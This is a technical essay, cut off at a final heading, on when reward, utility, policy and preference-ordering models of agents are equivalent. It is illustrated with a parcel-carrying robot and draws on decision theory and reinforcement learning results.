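# When formal models of agency are equivalent: rewards, utilities, policies and preference orderings

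## What the four models are and what it means for two of them to be equivalent

A formal model of agency is a mathematical description of something that chooses actions. It specifies what the agent can do, what may happen next, and what makes one course of action better than another. Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, uses four such models most often. They represent the agent as a maximiser of summed rewards, a maximiser of a utility function, a policy (just a rule for choosing actions), or a preference ordering over outcomes.

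Researchers regularly prove a result in one of these models and use it in another because they consider the two equivalent. But "equivalent" can refer to several relations, some much weaker than others, and an argument that needs a strong one can fail where only a weak one holds. There is also no official model of the agent to settle the matter. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) observes that reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has a standard mathematical model of the environment but none of the agent.

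### One robot, four descriptions

A robot stands in a storeroom with a parcel that belongs in the office next door. At each time step it can try to carry the parcel to the office, wait, or call a porter. Carrying succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise the door jams and the robot stays where it was. The porter always comes, takes the parcel and delivers it the next morning. Once the parcel has left the storeroom, the robot's actions have no further effect.

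The reward-based model represents this story as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In the notation of *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), an MDP has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities τ, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. The reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step from state s to state s′ by action a. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The robot's MDP has three states: the parcel is in the storeroom, in the office or with the porter. The reward is 1 for a delivery, 0.5 for handing the parcel to the porter and 0 for every other step, with γ = 0.9.

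A history is the sequence of states and actions that the robot goes through; most papers on reinforcement learning call it a trajectory. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A delivery after t wasted steps therefore has a return of 0.9 to the power t. If the robot always carries, its expected return V satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.98. If it tosses a coin at each step to choose between carrying and waiting, its expected return is about 0.87.

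A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent maximises the expected value of that number. The modeller chooses what counts as an outcome. If the outcome is only where the parcel ends up, with utility 1 for a delivery by the robot, 0.5 for the porter and 0 for the storeroom, then a delivery in a year is as good as a delivery now. If outcomes are whole histories, utility can depend on delay, and setting each history's utility equal to its return reproduces the reward-based model exactly.

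A policy gives a probability for each action in each state or, more generally, after each history. "In the storeroom, always carry" is a policy, and so is the coin toss. A policy doesn't specify a goal. We can use it to predict everything the robot will do in the storeroom, but not whether the robot would rather wait or call the porter if someone bricked up the door.

A preference ordering ranks alternatives without assigning them numbers. An ordering that agrees with the rewards above puts immediate delivery first and ranks each further step of delay lower. Handing the parcel to the porter at once ranks between delivering it six steps late and delivering it seven steps late, and a parcel that never leaves the storeroom ranks last. These comparisons are between histories that are certain to happen. But the robot's door jams at random, so the robot chooses between lotteries, which are probability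 distributions over outcomes. To guide the robot, the ordering must rank lotteries too.

### From a preference ordering to a utility function

An ordering of outcomes without risk is easy to represent with numbers. If there are finitely many options and the ordering ranks them all without cycles, any numbers that rise with the ranking will do. But these numbers don't determine how to rank lotteries. Suppose an agent prefers prompt delivery to late delivery, and late delivery to none. The numbers 10, 9 and 0 fit this ordering, and so do 10, 1 and 0. A fifty-fifty gamble between prompt delivery and no delivery averages 5 in both cases, which is worse than late delivery under the first numbering and better under the second.

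In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an ordering of lotteries can be represented by average utility if and only if it satisfies four axioms. Below, L, M and N are lotteries, and pL + (1 − p)N is the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.

- Completeness: for any L and M, either L is at least as good as M or M is at least as good as L.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
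- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the ordering, some probability p makes pL + (1 − p)N exactly as good as M.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above zero.

An ordering satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that L is at least as good as M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under L as under M. Philosophers dispute completeness in particular. Representing an ordering with a Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, about time.

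The proof constructs the utility function by assigning 1 to the best outcome, immediate delivery, and 0 to the worst, no delivery. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. For example, if a delivery one step late is as good as a 90 per cent chance of immediate delivery and a 10 per cent chance of none, its utility is 0.9. By independence, replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble leaves the lottery exactly as good. Each lottery therefore reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, and the better lottery is the one with the higher chance.

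The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. Any function u′ = a·u + b with a > 0 represents the same ordering, and no other function does, which is what "unique up to positive affine change" means. Therefore only ratios of differences between utilities carry information, and a single utility number carries none.

The theorem represents a pattern of preferences with a function, but it doesn't describe how the agent arrives at its choices. A robot that looks up "storeroom: carry" in a table and a robot that calculates expected utilities at every step can make identical choices, and the same function then describes both. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* states that maximising expected utility is not a decision procedure and that rational agents "merely act as if" they maximise it. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*,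 go further and argue that theorems of this type can neither establish what utilities are nor justify maximising their expected value.

An older disagreement concerns what a preference ordering describes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), economists have often identified preference with choice, whereas most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains choice. A policy therefore contains the agent's preferences on the economists' reading, at least for the choices that come up, but is only evidence about them on the philosophers' reading.

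### From the same optimum to the same behaviour

How similar two objectives are depends on what one compares. The table gives four reward functions for the robot. The first is the one used so far. "Jam" means a failed attempt to carry the parcel.

| Objective | Delivery | Jam | Wait | Call porter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery prize | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Porter penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Attempt pay | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
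| Delay fee | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The weakest equivalence relation in common use is having the **same optimal policies in one environment**. The delivery prize and the porter penalty are equivalent in this sense because always carrying is optimal under both. However, the order of the suboptimal policies differs. Calling the porter at once has value 0.5 under the delivery prize and −0.5 under the porter penalty, while waiting for ever has value 0 under both.

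Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions share their optimal policies. Take a first reward function, choose any number ψ(s) for each state, and require of the second reward function R₂ that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal under the first. The other actions may fall short by any amount, which is why agreement on the optimum leaves the rest of the ranking almost free.

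Two objectives can be called equivalent in an environment if they rank all policies there in the same order. An objective that ranks all policies correctly is more useful in practice than one that only identifies the optimal policy correctly, because training often doesn't reach the optimal policy. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a main reason for comparing objectives by their rankings.

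The delivery prize and attempt pay rank all policies alike as long as the door jams one time in five. An attempt then earns 0.8 on average whether the robot collects 1 for each success or 0.8 for each try. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions produce the same ranking in a given environment if and only if one can turn the first into the second by some mixture of three operations:

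- multiplying all rewards by a positive constant;
- moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average the same, as attempt pay does;
- potential shaping, which picks a number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step.

Sharing an optimum is easily confused with sharing a ranking because the two go together in one much-studied setting, where a designer wants a bonus that can be added to any reward function without changing the optimal policies. A proposition in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that such a bonus also preserves the entire ranking of policies. If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies are optimal. They must remain optimal when the bonus is added, so they all receive the same total from it. Adding the bonus to any other reward function therefore changes every policy's total by the same constant, which leaves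 the ranking unchanged. This result applies to bonuses that are safe for every reward function, so it does not imply that two particular objectives with the same optimum, such as the delivery prize and the porter penalty, share a ranking.

Two reward functions can also partly agree, and comparing their values directly is a poor way to measure how much. A reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its own negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite order. Skalse and Abate (2024) construct a family of distances that avoids this problem in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank policies the same way, and it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss that can come from optimising one when the other is the true reward function.

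**Same ranking in every environment.** Suppose the door rusts until it jams 19 times in 20. If the robot is rewarded for delivery, its best policy is now to call the porter, which yields 0.5, while always carrying yields only about 0.34. If it is rewarded for each attempt, its best policy is to keep pushing at the door, which yields about 5.5, because after each failure it can earn another 0.8. The best action therefore depends on which reward the robot has, even though the two were indistinguishable under every policy in the old building. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever a new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old one's, a reward function that ranked policies perfectly in the old environment can have any average values in the new one.

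The delay fee is a safer change because it comes from the delivery prize by potential shaping, with Φ equal to 1 in the storeroom and 0 elsewhere. Every history's return is exactly 1 lower under the delay fee than under the delivery prize, which is again the affine change of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, with a = 1 and b = −1. Shaping changes a return only by the potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence, so *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats rewards that differ by shaping as equivalent even when the environment's dynamics change.

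Agreeing on all policies in every MDP is slightly weaker than agreeing on all lotteries over histories. Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions have the stronger kind of agreement exactly when they differ only by shaping and positive scaling. They also give a small example of rewards that agree on policies but not on lotteries, and it fits the robot. Suppose one objective gives a reward of 1 for a jam and 0.5 for a delivery, another gives 0.5 for a jam and 1 for a delivery, and neither rewards anything else. In any given building, each objective gives a fixed positive average reward per attempt, so both rank all policies alike. But the first ranks a history with just one jam above a history with just one delivery, and the second ranks them the other way. A utility function over histories ranks all lotteries over them, including some that do not arise from any policy in any MDP.

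**Same behaviour under learning and limited computation.** Objectives that agree on every lottery can still produce different behaviour in agents that learn or make mistakes. For example, a simple learner might estimate the value of each action (its Q-value), starting from zero. It takes the action with the highest estimate and waits if there is a tie. Under the delivery prize, waiting gives a reward of 0, so its estimates never change and it waits for ever. Under the delay fee, its first wait gives a reward of −0.1, so it tries the other actions and learns that carrying loses the least reward.

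*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential shaping and reported that a well-chosen potential can cut learning time substantially. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) explains the effect by showing that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that has the original rewards but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The delay fee has the same effect on the robot as an initial estimate of 1 for every action in the storeroom.

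Doubling all rewards changes no ranking, but it does change how a Boltzmann-rational agent behaves. This common model of an imperfect agent makes each action more likely the better it is, by an exponential rule, so the agent makes fewer mistakes when rewards are doubled. Skalse and colleagues find that its policy stays the same under shaping and under the redistribution of reward between results, but not under scaling.

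All of these relations hold between two particular objectives. Claims about whole models, such as "rewards can express any preference", are about formats for writing objectives down, and they need a separate definition. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 such formats. They count one format as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. This definition allows a different reward function for each environment. Rewards and another format can therefore be equally expressive even if no single reward function ranks policies the same way as a given objective in every environment.

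### The form of a goal and its content

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe these differences with terms from linguistics. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but have the same meaning. They propose treating rewards and values as the form of a goal and a preference ordering over policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the ordering that the whole reward function produces. Two reward functions with the same ordering therefore express the same goal, and potential shaping is like changing a sentence from active to passive.

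The distinction is useful because formats with the same content can differ in what one can compute with them. Markov rewards permit dynamic programming, which finds the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it. A system that stores the whole probability distribution of future returns, not just the average, captures the same preferences by Abel and Ho's account, but can generalise better to new situations. Their example is a person who wants to eat out less. "Cook at home more" means nearly the same thing and is easier to plan for, because it is simpler to think of one dish than of all the restaurants to avoid.

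Policies are a poor format for combining goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that can take one route to collect a big cheese and a small blue one, or another route to collect the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes sends the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. Combining the two goals before planning produces a route that collects all three.

Abel and Ho are less strict about which equivalence determines content. Their general account uses the ordering of policies, but when they discuss shaping, they say that it preserves optimal behaviour. Shaping preserves both, so the choice makes no difference there. But the delivery prize and the porter penalty produce the same optimal behaviour and order policies differently, so whether they have the same content depends on which equivalence is used.

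Even with that relation fixed, translating between models can introduce assumptions that are not explicit in either one. Abel and colleagues list several of the relevant topics, including embedded agency and limited resources, as mostly beyond the basic mathematical language of reinforcement learning. Some of these assumptions concern time, because a discounted sum determines how much a delay matters, while an ordering of end states need not account for delay. Others concern embeddedness, because an MDP puts the agent outside its environment, whereas a real robot is part of the building and people can modify it, predict it or switch it off. Others concern computation, because an optimal policy and a consistent ordering of all lotteries both describe an agent that knows every consequence of its beliefs and calculates without using any resources.

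## Summed rewards and utilities over whole histories

A history's return can serve as its utility, but it is less obvious that any utility can be split into rewards for single steps. Stuart Armstrong's *Utility versus Reward function* (2018) examines both directions in four theorems. If the agent knows how many steps it will take, both translations always work. If the history has no end, every bounded discounted reward function still gives a bounded utility function, but the reverse translation can fail.

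Armstrong's reward functions assign a number to each finite history, so a reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, not only the latest transition. His utility functions assign a number to each world, which includes the agent's whole history. Including the history matters for goals about how an outcome comes about. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined someone killing a population and replacing it with happier people. A utility function over end states that ranks the happier population higher must rank the replacement above leaving the original population alone, but a utility function over histories can rank it lower because of the killing.

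### A known number of steps

Suppose the parcel robot has two time steps and doesn't discount. Under attempt pay, it earns 0.8 for each attempt to carry the parcel and 0.5 for calling the porter. The utility of a complete history is the sum of its rewards. If the robot attempts to carry the parcel on the first step and the door jams, it has already earned 0.8. Trying again, calling the porter or waiting would then add 0.8, 0.5 or 0 respectively, for total utilities of 1.6, 1.3 or 0.8. Each utility is 0.8 more than the remaining reward, so maximising either one ranks the options the same way. Armstrong's first theorem generalises this result. The two objectives differ by the rewards already received, which no later action can change.

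The second theorem starts from a utility function. Choose any fixed policy as a reference, and let V(h) be the expected utility if the agent follows that policy from history h onwards. The reward for the step from hₘ₋₁ to hₘ is the change in this number:

R(hₘ) = V(hₘ) − V(hₘ₋₁)

Armstrong subtracts nothing on the first step. The rewards after step m add up to V(hₙ) − V(hₘ), where n is the last step, because the intermediate values cancel. The agent has no choices left after step n, so V(hₙ) is the utility of the complete history. V(hₘ) depends on the past and on the reference policy, but not on what the agent does after step m.

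For example, the earlier utility function depends only on where the parcel ends up, with 1 for the office, 0.5 for the porter and 0 for the storeroom. The reference policy is to call the porter at the next opportunity, so V is 0.5 after a jam on the first step. On the second step, a delivery raises V to 1, for a reward of 0.5. Calling the porter leaves V unchanged, for a reward of 0, and another jam or a wait lowers V to 0, for a reward of −0.5.

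| Second action after a jam | Expected utility | Expected remaining reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Call porter | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The difference is zero at the start because there is no past. A robot that always carries has an expected utility of 0.96, which is the sum of its expected rewards of 0.9 on the first step and 0.06 on the second.

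The choice of reference policy changes the rewards but not the ranking. If the reference policy is to wait, the construction gives the delivery prize from the previous section, and the two versions differ by potential shaping. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves a closely related result about supervising reasoning step by step. The advantage function of any policy, which measures how much a step changes expected success, can serve as an optimal step reward. Using expected success itself as the reward can lead to worse results, because levels of success don't cancel when added up, and an agent may collect more reward by staying in promising positions than by finishing.

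### Histories without an end

If a process has no last step, the plain sum of its rewards may be infinite. Discounting prevents this. For example, if no reward exceeds 1 in size and γ = 0.9, no return exceeds 10. Armstrong's third theorem again takes the return as the utility. After m steps, the expected utility equals the discounted rewards already received plus γᵐ times the expected future return. Expected utility and expected future return therefore rank the remaining policies the same way. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives another interpretation of discounting, in which the process has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, for instance because a robot breaks down, so the agent has a finite horizon of unknown length.

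The reverse translation uses the same changes in V as before, but divides each one by the discount that will apply to it. The discounted rewards then cancel as they did in the finite case. However, there is no final step at which V becomes the utility of a complete history. Armstrong's fourth theorem therefore requires that the utility "asymptotically ignores the future". This means that the difference in expected utility between following any two policies from a given step onward must shrink to zero as that step gets later.

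Even then the rewards may be unbounded. Suppose an agent can choose action a or action b at every step, and choosing a at step i adds 1/i² to its utility. The utility never exceeds about 1.64. But with "always b" as the reference policy and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the reward for choosing a is about 3 at the hundredth step and about 32,000 at the two-hundredth. A discount factor closer to 1 only delays the growth, because 1/i² shrinks more slowly than γⁱ for any γ below 1. If choosing a at step i adds βⁱ instead of 1/i², the rewards grow without limit when β is greater than γ (Armstrong's post has this inequality the wrong way round), and setting γ equal to β keeps them bounded.

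### A utility that forbids one action

Armstrong's counterexample to the reverse translation uses the same two actions, a and b. Utility is 1 if the agent always chooses a and 0 if it ever chooses b. The reference policy is again "always b", so V is 0 after every history and all the rewards are 0. An agent that maximises these rewards has no reason to avoid b, although "always a" would give it a utility of 1.

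With a finite horizon of n steps, the same construction gives a reward of 1 on the last step if the agent has never chosen b. A longer horizon postpones this reward. The construction fails with an infinite horizon because there is no last step on which to give the reward.

Changing the reference policy to "always a" makes the construction work. V is then 1 until the agent first chooses b and 0 afterwards, so the only change is a drop of 1. Dividing by the discount gives a reward of −1/γᵗ if the first b comes at time t, counting from zero, and 0 at every other step. The return is −1 if the agent ever chooses b and 0 otherwise, which is the utility minus 1. Armstrong's summary states that "not all bounded utility functions have a corresponding reward function". The counterexample supports this only for bounded rewards. The penalty here grows without limit as t increases, and with γ = 0.9 it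 is about 194 at time 50.

A bounded penalty misranks some policies. Suppose the penalty for the first b is always 1. One policy chooses b immediately with probability 0.1 and never afterwards, so its expected utility is 0.9. Another always makes its first choice of b at time 100, so its utility is 0. With γ = 0.9, their expected returns are −0.1 and about −0.00003, so the policy that is certain to break the rule has the higher expected return. Multiplying the penalty by a positive constant doesn't change this ranking, and for any γ below 1 the same reversal occurs if the second policy chooses b late enough.

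"Always a" is still the best policy under the bounded penalty if the agent is free to follow it. In an environment that offers only gambles like these two, the optimal policy changes too. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version for the goal of eventually reaching some state. In a small environment they describe, every bounded discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, makes a wrong policy optimal for some transition probabilities. The proof makes the reliable route to the goal so slow that a quick, risky route has a higher return. They note that a similar proof works for the goal of avoiding a state forever.

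### Why bounded rewards fail

The underlying property is continuity. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, call an objective uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two histories that share their first H steps have values within ε of each other. Discounted returns have this property if rewards are bounded. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, two such histories differ in return by at most 2γᴴ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, events after the first 73 steps can change the return by at most 0.01.

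The utility that forbids b is not continuous. Two histories can agree for a million steps and still differ in utility by 1, because the agent chooses b on the next step in only one of them. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) proves that returns are continuous even if rewards and discount factors depend on the whole history, as long as the rewards are bounded and the discount factors stay below some limit less than 1. Such returns therefore can't represent this utility.

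The same mismatch appears when we compare policies. An agent that chooses b with probability one in a million at each step will eventually choose it, so its expected utility is 0, the same as for an agent that always chooses b. The expected utility is 1 only if the probability of choosing b is exactly zero. Subramani and colleagues show that a policy's value under a Markov reward changes continuously with the policy. If that value is the same for every positive probability of choosing b, it must also be the same at zero. No bounded Markov reward can therefore rank "never b" above all other policies while ranking those others equal.

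A continuous utility can still require unbounded rewards, as the one with weights of 1/i² does. Bounded rewards are enough if the influence of the future shrinks at least as fast as βᵐ for some β below 1. But continuity does mean that a long enough finite part of a history approximately determines its utility. Yang and colleagues prove that an agent can therefore learn a nearly optimal policy for any uniformly continuous objective from a limited number of samples. Their algorithm cuts every history off after H steps and solves the resulting finite problem. Alur and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm has a comparable guarantee for the goal of avoiding a state for ever. Translating that goal exactly into rewards with a growing penalty doesn't make it any easier to learn.

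Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximises expected return in a vast range of possible environments. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend it to utility functions over histories, and they require continuity so that an optimal policy exists. In their example of what can go wrong, the agent gets an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the first time it takes a certain action. The agent should take the action at some point, but waiting one more step is always better. Continuity is sufficient here but not necessary, because the policy "always a" is optimal for Armstrong's discontinuous utility.

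### A utility that requires acting infinitely often

Unbounded rewards can represent "never choose *b*" because a single choice of *b* is enough to show that the agent has broken the rule. They cannot represent every discontinuous utility. For example, they cannot represent a utility that is 1 if the agent chooses *a* infinitely often and 0 otherwise, because no finite history determines whether the agent will do so.

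Suppose some rewards on finite histories reproduced this utility, with a convergent sum on every infinite history. The rewards may be arbitrarily large and may already include the discount. The agent can choose b until the running total is close to 0, which must happen eventually because choosing b for ever from then on would give a utility of 0. It can then choose a until the total is close to 1, which must also happen because choosing a for ever would give a utility of 1. If it keeps alternating in this way, the resulting history contains a infinitely often, so its total should converge to 1. But the running total keeps returning close to 0, so it doesn't converge, and therefore no such rewards exist.

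The long-run average reward per step can do better than a sum, but only at preserving optimal policies. Alur and colleagues show that no single finite-memory reward rule that observes only whether the required event occurs can work in every environment. Any such rule gives a lower average when the event is very rare, so it may favour a 99 per cent chance of frequent events over the certainty of rare ones. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) solves this by constructing a separate rule for each set of states and actions. The agent gets an average reward of 1 if it settles into one of a fixed list of behaviour patterns that satisfy the goal, however rarely the event occurs within that pattern.

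### Approximate estimates

Armstrong says he has shown the equivalence only for logically omniscient agents, which know every consequence of their beliefs. The rewards in the reverse translation are differences between exact expected utilities. In chess, for example, the reward for a move would be the exact change in the probability of winning under the reference policy, and a real agent has to estimate that change.

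Errors in the estimates are harmless if the agent uses the same estimates throughout and counts every reward until the end, because the errors then cancel. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses rewards of this form to train robots. It freezes a model that predicts progress on a task and adds the discounted change in predicted progress to the ordinary reward. But suppose an agent moves to a position that it values at 0.9, then revises that estimate to 0.4 before its next move. The rewards then include 0.5 that corresponds to no gain in utility, and the agent may learn to seek out positions that it overrates at first.

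Formally equal objectives can also differ in how easy they are to pursue. Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two buttons. If the only reward is for opening the lock, an agent that presses buttons at random earns it about once in a million attempts. The reward could instead be the change in the probability of success under a reference policy that is right 90 per cent of the time. That policy opens the lock in about 14 of 100 trials after a correct first choice and never after a wrong one, so a hundred trials are usually enough to identify the right button before moving on to the next choice. If the reference policy pressed buttons at random, a hundred trials would almost certainly show no success after either button. By Armstrong's second theorem, all three objectives rank policies identically.

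Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, applied a similar idea to language models that solve mathematical problems. They rewarded each step of a solution for the change in the probability that a separate "prover" model would reach the correct answer. Adding this to the reward for correct answers made training five to six times as sample-efficient. Neither a very weak prover nor a very strong one separates good steps from bad, because the weak one rarely succeeds from any step and the strong one can recover from bad steps.

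Their method is not an exact translation, because each update credits a step with its own progress but not with that of later steps. If it included the later steps, the changes would cancel, and the average update would differ only in size from the one produced by rewarding correct answers alone. The departure from equivalence therefore accounts for at least part of the gain, but it also means that errors in the estimates no longer cancel. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that learned scores for individual steps can reward fluent but incorrect solutions, and corrects the scores of incorrect solutions to remove this bias.

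## Preferences over histories and Markov rewards

Armstrong's rewards can depend on everything that has happened so far, while standard reinforcement learning algorithms use Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest transition. Many utility functions over histories have no equivalent Markov reward. Those that have one satisfy a condition about time that is not one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

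This condition determines the scope of the well-known reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004 by Richard Sutton, co-author of a classic textbook on reinforcement learning. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives at each step. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If Sutton's hypothesis and McCarthy's definition are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out exactly which goals the hypothesis is true of, rather than confirming or refuting it.

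### Turning the hypothesis into a theorem

Bowling and colleagues represent a goal as a preference ordering over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. A history is a sequence of transitions, each an observation followed by an action. The goal is defined without reference to the environment, which only limits the lotteries a policy can produce.

Two assumptions link goals to policies and rewards. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its lottery over the histories so far is always at least as good as the other's. A reward expresses the goal if ranking all policies by their expected total reward, from some step onwards, gives the same order. The discount factor γ(t) is between 0 and 1, can differ for each transition t, and multiplies all the rewards that come after that transition.

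This way of comparing policies covers tasks that end and tasks that go on forever, including those where the goal is a high average reward per step. Abel and Ho call it one natural view among several. It can leave policies unranked even though the preferences over histories are complete. For example, if one policy's total alternates forever between 0 and 1 while another's stays at 0.5, neither policy gets ahead permanently.

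The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already give a utility function u over histories. The reward for a transition can then be the change in utility that it causes, much as in Armstrong's construction, but calculating that change may require remembering the whole history. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward r(t) exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. The utility function then has the form

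u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the history that starts with transition t and continues with h, and the empty history has utility 0.

### What the fifth axiom requires

The axiom follows from this formula in a few steps. Let A and B be lotteries over histories, and let V be expected utility. Putting the same transition in front of both gives

V(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)V(A)

V(t·B) = r(t) + γ(t)V(B).

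Subtracting the second line from the first removes the reward:

V(t·A) − V(t·B) = γ(t)[V(A) − V(B)].

Now move the negative terms to the opposite sides and divide by 1 + γ(t). The weights on each side then add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a lottery. The two lotteries must be equally good, which we write as ~. Temporal γ-indifference is the requirement that, for all A and B and every transition t,

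1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

The proof in the other direction takes B to be the empty history and defines r(t) as the utility of the history containing only t. The axiom then becomes the formula for u(t·h).

In words, putting the same transition before two alternatives multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). This factor is nonnegative and can depend on the transition but not on the alternatives. The shared transition can therefore weaken or remove a preference, but never reverse it. If γ(t) = 1 and two histories are equally likely, the agent doesn't care which of them t delays, even if it strongly prefers one to the other.

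The delivery prize from the first section satisfies the axiom. Immediate delivery is worth 1 and calling the porter immediately is worth 0.5. Waiting one step multiplies both values by 0.9. The weights are 1/1.9 and 0.9/1.9, or about 0.53 and 0.47. A 53 per cent chance of delayed delivery and a 47 per cent chance of calling the porter immediately is worth 0.71. A 53 per cent chance of calling the porter after the delay and a 47 per cent chance of immediate delivery is also worth 0.71.

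Bowling and colleagues' reward function is unique up to a positive scale factor. Potential shaping can change preferences in their setting because histories can stop at any step. On a history that stops after n steps, shaping with a constant discount γ adds γⁿ times the potential of the final state, and that state can depend on what the agent did. This term vanishes only as the history becomes infinitely long.

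### Fetching a parcel once

Suppose a robot can only fetch a parcel (F) or idle (I) at each step. If its goal is to fetch at least once, a history has utility 1 if it contains a fetch and 0 otherwise. A Markov reward can express this goal if the discount can depend on the action. Fetching earns a reward of 1 and has a discount of 0, so later rewards don't count. Idling earns 0 and has a discount of 1, so later rewards count in full.

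A fixed positive discount can't express the same goal. If fetching earns r, fetching twice in a row earns r + γr, so the second fetch increases the return. A fixed discount of 0 doesn't work either, because a fetch after a single idle step would add nothing to the return.

Now suppose the goal is to fetch exactly once, with utility 1 for one fetch and 0 for none or for several. The robot ranks lotteries by the expected value of this utility, so its preferences satisfy all four classical axioms, but they violate the fifth. A first fetch raises utility by 1 and a second lowers it by 1, so the axiom would require γ(F) = −1, and discounts can't be negative. Allowing negative discounts wouldn't help, because γ(F) = −1 would give utility 1 to every odd number of fetches.

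The problem also appears in the ranking of policies. Suppose a Markov reward ranks fetching once and then idling for ever above idling from the start. After the first fetch, the robot has the same two options with the same rewards. Fetching again must therefore be better than idling, or equally good if γ(F) = 0, but the goal requires it to be worse.

### Adding a counter

Adding a counter to the state that records whether the robot has fetched zero times, once, or more than once solves this problem. The robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching when the counter is at zero, −1 for fetching when it is at one, and 0 for everything else, with a discount of 1. The total is 1 after exactly one fetch and 0 otherwise. A smaller fixed discount would not work. With γ = 0.9, a robot that fetches immediately and again ten steps later would get a total of 0.65 instead of 0.

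The repair changes the robot's problem. Its policy must now depend on the counter, so it needs to observe the counter or remember its own actions. A robot that can do neither has to use the same probability of fetching at every step. Over ten steps, the best probability is 0.1, which produces exactly one fetch only 39 per cent of the time. A learning algorithm also has to find the right action separately for each counter value.

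Whether a goal has a Markov reward depends on what the state includes. If the state stores the whole history, every goal over finite histories that satisfies the four classical axioms has a Markov reward. The fifth axiom therefore restricts goals only once we have fixed the state. But if the state stores the whole history, the robot never visits the same state twice, and with two actions there are 1,024 possible histories after ten steps and over a million after twenty.

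A discount that drops to 0 acts as a limited kind of memory. Bowling and colleagues also consider a designer who multiplies each reward by the earlier discounts before sending it to the agent. For the goal of fetching at least once, this designer gives a reward of 1 for the first fetch and 0 for every later one, so the designer must remember whether the robot has already fetched. The memory is limited because the product of past discounts can shrink the value of a later fetch but can't make a positive value negative.

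*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest sufficient memory from the preferences themselves, for problems with a known number of steps. Two histories share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, each possible continuation is equally good after either one, and they still match after any identical next step. For the fetching robot, this rule produces the three-valued counter. But it doesn't guarantee a small memory, because a goal may depend on every detail of the past.

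Haskell also allows preferences that don't maximise expected utility. One function combines current consumption with the value of the future, and another reduces an uncertain future to a single value. Both can depend on the past, so the model can describe someone whose attitude to risk changes with wealth, or whose enjoyment of a given level of consumption depends on habit. A Markov reward is the special case in which the value of the future is an average, the agent discounts it and adds it to the current reward, and neither function depends on the past.

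### Discounts above 1

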